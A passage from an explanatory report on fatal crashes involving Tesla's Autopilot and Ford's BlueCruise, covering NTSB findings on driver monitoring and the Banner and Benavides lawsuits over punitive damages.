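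### The NTSB's 2026 findings on Ford

The NTSB considered Level 2 systems again on March 31, 2026, at a public meeting on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In February 2024, a Ford hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The following month, another Ford hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. In both crashes, as at Delray Beach, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes.

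Interstates are limited-access roads, so the restriction the NTSB had sought for Autopilot would not have prevented these deaths. A torque sensor would not have helped either, because BlueCruise is designed for hands-free driving. The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring missed some glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Replacing torque sensors with gaze monitoring therefore does not guarantee that drivers pay attention.

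Ford also let drivers using BlueCruise turn off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. The NTSB said drivers could disable the braking because there were no federal performance standards. It asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA for stronger guidelines and standards, and for rules requiring cars to record crash data and report crashes automatically.

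The NTSB had made similar requests about data in 2017 and about driver monitoring in 2020. It is unclear how the NTSB now classifies H-17-38, H-17-41 and H-17-42. NHTSA requested that H-17-38 be closed but could not close it itself. In June 2020, NHTSA wrote that it would consider "potential actions" on driver monitoring once its research was complete, but almost six years later the NTSB was still asking for a federal standard.

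## What did the courts decide about Tesla's responsibility?

No court decided whether Tesla was liable for Banner's death. A Florida appeals court ruled in February 2025 that his estate could not seek punitive damages, and Tesla settled the rest of the case a few months later. In August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death in another 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida and awarded about $243 million against the company. Tesla has appealed.

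### The estate's claims

Banner's widow, Kim Banner, sued on behalf of his estate in Palm Beach County in August 2019. The trucking company later settled with her confidentially and left the case.

The estate sued Tesla for strict liability and negligence. A negligence claim requires proof that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, but a strict liability claim over a defective product does not. According to Kuntz's summary, the complaint alleged that the Model 3 lacked "safe and effective" automatic emergency braking, which other manufacturers had put in cheaper cars as early as the 2015 model year. The manufacturers NHTSA surveyed after Brown's death had not designed their systems for crossing traffic either, which weakens the comparison.

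The estate also listed eight incidents in which Autopilot was on and failed to prevent a serious collision. Its expert witness, Mary Cummings, testified that Tesla had caused Banner's death in as many as 20 ways. Tesla replied that Banner was a software engineer who rebuilt and repaired his own cars, and that he had declined to buy the Full Self-Driving option. It also cited the warnings in the manual and on the car's screen.

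### The order allowing punitive damages

Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. In Florida, a plaintiff can seek them only after showing a judge evidence that provides a reasonable basis for them. In November 2023, Judge Reid Scott found that the estate had done so. He also refused to dismiss the suit, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit blaming Tesla's Autopilot for driver's death can go to trial* (2023).

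Scott gave three grounds for his order, and each overlaps with the NTSB's criticisms:

| Scott's ground | The NTSB's position |
|---|---|
| Tesla knew of the cross-traffic risk but did not fix the technology, warn drivers adequately or advertise it accurately | Autopilot should not operate on roads with cross traffic; advertising was not among the contributing factors |
| Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to limited-access highways | Manufacturers should restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they designed them for (H-17-41) |
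| Tesla monitored drivers by steering-wheel torque instead of a camera | Torque is a poor measure of attention, and manufacturers should find a better one (H-17-42), not necessarily a camera |

Scott went further than the NTSB on what Tesla knew. He called the crash "eerily similar" to Brown's and wrote that one could reasonably conclude Tesla was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023).

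Scott also criticized a 2016 Tesla video that opened with a statement that the car was "driving itself". The Associated Press reported that Tesla employees acknowledged under questioning that the car had used mapping software unavailable to the public and had hit a fence during filming. Scott thought some ordinary consumers would surely believe that Teslas could drive themselves. That finding concerned buyers in general and did not establish what Banner believed.

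### Why a jury could not have seen the NTSB's conclusions

Despite this overlap, the estate could not have shown jurors the NTSB's report on the crash to prove its case. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used" in a suit for damages resulting from a matter the report mentions.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* applies the bar to reports containing the NTSB's determinations, including probable cause, and to shorter "briefs" such as the one on Delray Beach. Investigators' factual reports are admissible. Jurors could therefore have learned how fast Banner was driving and when the car last detected his hands, but not that the NTSB considered Autopilot's design a contributing factor.

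An expert could still have reached the same conclusion independently from the facts, but relying on the NTSB for it would have been risky. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington State excluded both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

It is less clear whether the bar covered the 2017 recommendations. The estate cited NTSB warnings as evidence that Tesla knew of the danger. On the statute's wording, it had a plausible argument that the bar did not apply to the Williston report, because that report came out 18 months before the crash and could not have mentioned it. The appeals court did not address the point.

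### Why the appeals court reversed

On February 26, 2025, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Scott's order. Kuntz, who wrote the opinion, relied on a 1986 Florida Supreme Court decision about a Chrysler whose fuel tank exploded after a rear-end collision, killing a passenger. The supreme court rejected a jury's award of $3 million in punitive damages, holding that such damages required more than even gross negligence by the manufacturer. It must have shown a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

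Kuntz took the test from Florida's jury instruction on manslaughter. Under that test, Tesla must have known, or reasonably should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to cause death or great bodily injury. He found that the evidence did not support this, because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse, as was industry practice. He added that the law did not hold Tesla responsible for omitting features that nobody had developed and Tesla had never promised.

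The argument that the technology did not exist is reasonable for braking at crossing traffic. It does not fit Scott's other two grounds, the lack of a limit on which roads Autopilot could be used on and the lack of a driver-facing camera, because General Motors' Super Cruise already had both features. Kuntz's analysis did not discuss road limits or cameras separately.

That gap does not make the result wrong, because a company can pass up a safer design without its conduct coming close to manslaughter. Kuntz also quoted an earlier ruling in which his court said the state supreme court had "all but eliminated" punitive damages in product cases, and he wrote that this remained largely true.

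### Complying with rules that did not exist

The court's emphasis on regulatory compliance is in tension with the NTSB's findings. No federal standard restricted where Level 2 systems could operate or specified how they should monitor drivers, so Autopilot could meet every standard and still have both of the weaknesses the NTSB identified. The NTSB criticized NHTSA for not acting on such limits, but the lack of a standard helped Tesla in court.

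The two positions are partly compatible because the NTSB and the court had different tasks. The NTSB was looking for ways to prevent another crash, and it can recommend a safeguard even if no one has broken a rule. The court had to decide whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish. Following the rules and common practice is evidence against recklessness, and all six manufacturers that received the NTSB's recommendations used torque sensors.

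But compliance with the rules is weaker evidence when a federal agency has warned the company about the specific problem they don't cover, as the NTSB had in 2017. Kuntz listed the government warnings among the estate's allegations but did not weigh them in his analysis, which is the least satisfactory part of the opinion.

The ruling left the strict liability and negligence claims in place, and the manslaughter standard did not apply to them. A jury could still have found the car defective, or Tesla careless, and awarded compensation.

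Tesla's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, described the ruling more broadly in *Appellate Victory on Tesla’s Autopilot Technology* (2025). It called the ruling "precedent-setting" and said the trial court had allowed the claim because of "aspirational statements" about Autopilot's future. That account leaves out Scott's criticisms of the car's design.

### The settlement

Tesla settled with Banner's estate, according to a July 7, 2025, court filing reported by Claims Journal. The terms are confidential, and the family's lawyer would not comment on the amount. In 2024, Tesla had also settled with the family of Walter Huang, the driver killed at Mountain View, as that case headed toward trial. The Banner settlement is weak evidence of the strength of the claims, since either side may have wanted to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

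### The Benavides verdict

Tesla went to trial in Miami that month over a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019, eight weeks after Banner's. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, gives the pretrial facts. George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He had pressed the accelerator, raising his speed to 62 mph and overriding the system's 45 mph cap. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or use its emergency brakes.

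| | Banner | Benavides |
|---|---|---|
| Person killed | The Tesla's driver | A bystander |
| Road | Divided highway with cross traffic | Undivided two-lane road with a stop sign |
| Driver's distraction | Unknown | Reaching for a dropped phone |
| Autopilot's warnings to the driver | None on the final drive | 23 lockouts in three months, including one on the final drive |
| Punitive damages | Appeals court barred the claim | Jury awarded $200 million |
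| Outcome | Confidential settlement | Verdict of about $243 million, under appeal |

The Benavides plaintiffs could cite McGee's Autopilot lockouts. Banner's case had no similar evidence because he had been on Autopilot for only ten seconds before his crash. McGee often ended a lockout by shifting into park and back into drive. Cummings, who also testified in this case, thought the 2023 recall software would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot before the crash, but she conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

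The victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, also differed from those in earlier cases because they had not been driving and had never agreed to Tesla's terms. In the earlier cases, Tesla could blame the person who had died or whose family was suing. It won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in 2023 (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault*). The driver in that case had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

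### Why the Benavides judge allowed punitive damages

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but she let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and had failed to warn of its dangers. On punitive damages, she cited Tesla's refusal to restrict Autopilot by location despite the NTSB's recommendation, which she misdated to 2016. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and increase profit.

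Bloom gave less weight than Kuntz to Tesla's warnings. She considered the messages on the car's screen closer to instructions than to warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The Autosteer notice Banner accepted did not mention it either. The owner's manual did, but McGee had not read it, and Bloom left it to the jury to consider whether the electronic manual was too hard to access.

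She gave two main reasons for not following the Banner decision. The appeals court had ruled on whether the estate could add a claim to its complaint, so the record was less developed. That record also appeared to contain no evidence of Tesla's knowledge, of other manufacturers' ability to avoid the danger or of Tesla's own ability to fix it.

The first reason is stronger than the second. A fuller record can fill gaps in an earlier one, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida had an engineering expert's report that Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot on McGee's road. But Scott had found evidence of Tesla's knowledge in the Banner case, and the appeals court had concluded that this evidence was insufficient, not that there was none.

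### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School (2025). The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it.

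Tesla took the case to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Electrek also reported that Bloom had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

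The Banner decision is now central to the dispute over punitive damages. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argued that the decision "compels" the court to reject the award. They cited a rule that federal courts applying Florida law must follow the state's appeals courts unless persuasive evidence shows that its supreme court would disagree. Bloom had given the decision no more weight than other Florida appellate rulings. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the company had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish.

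Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it could reduce them. The business groups cited a Florida limit of three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million. The groups argued that it should apply only to Tesla's share, which would permit up to $127.71 million and cut the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending on a case page last updated July 9, 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.
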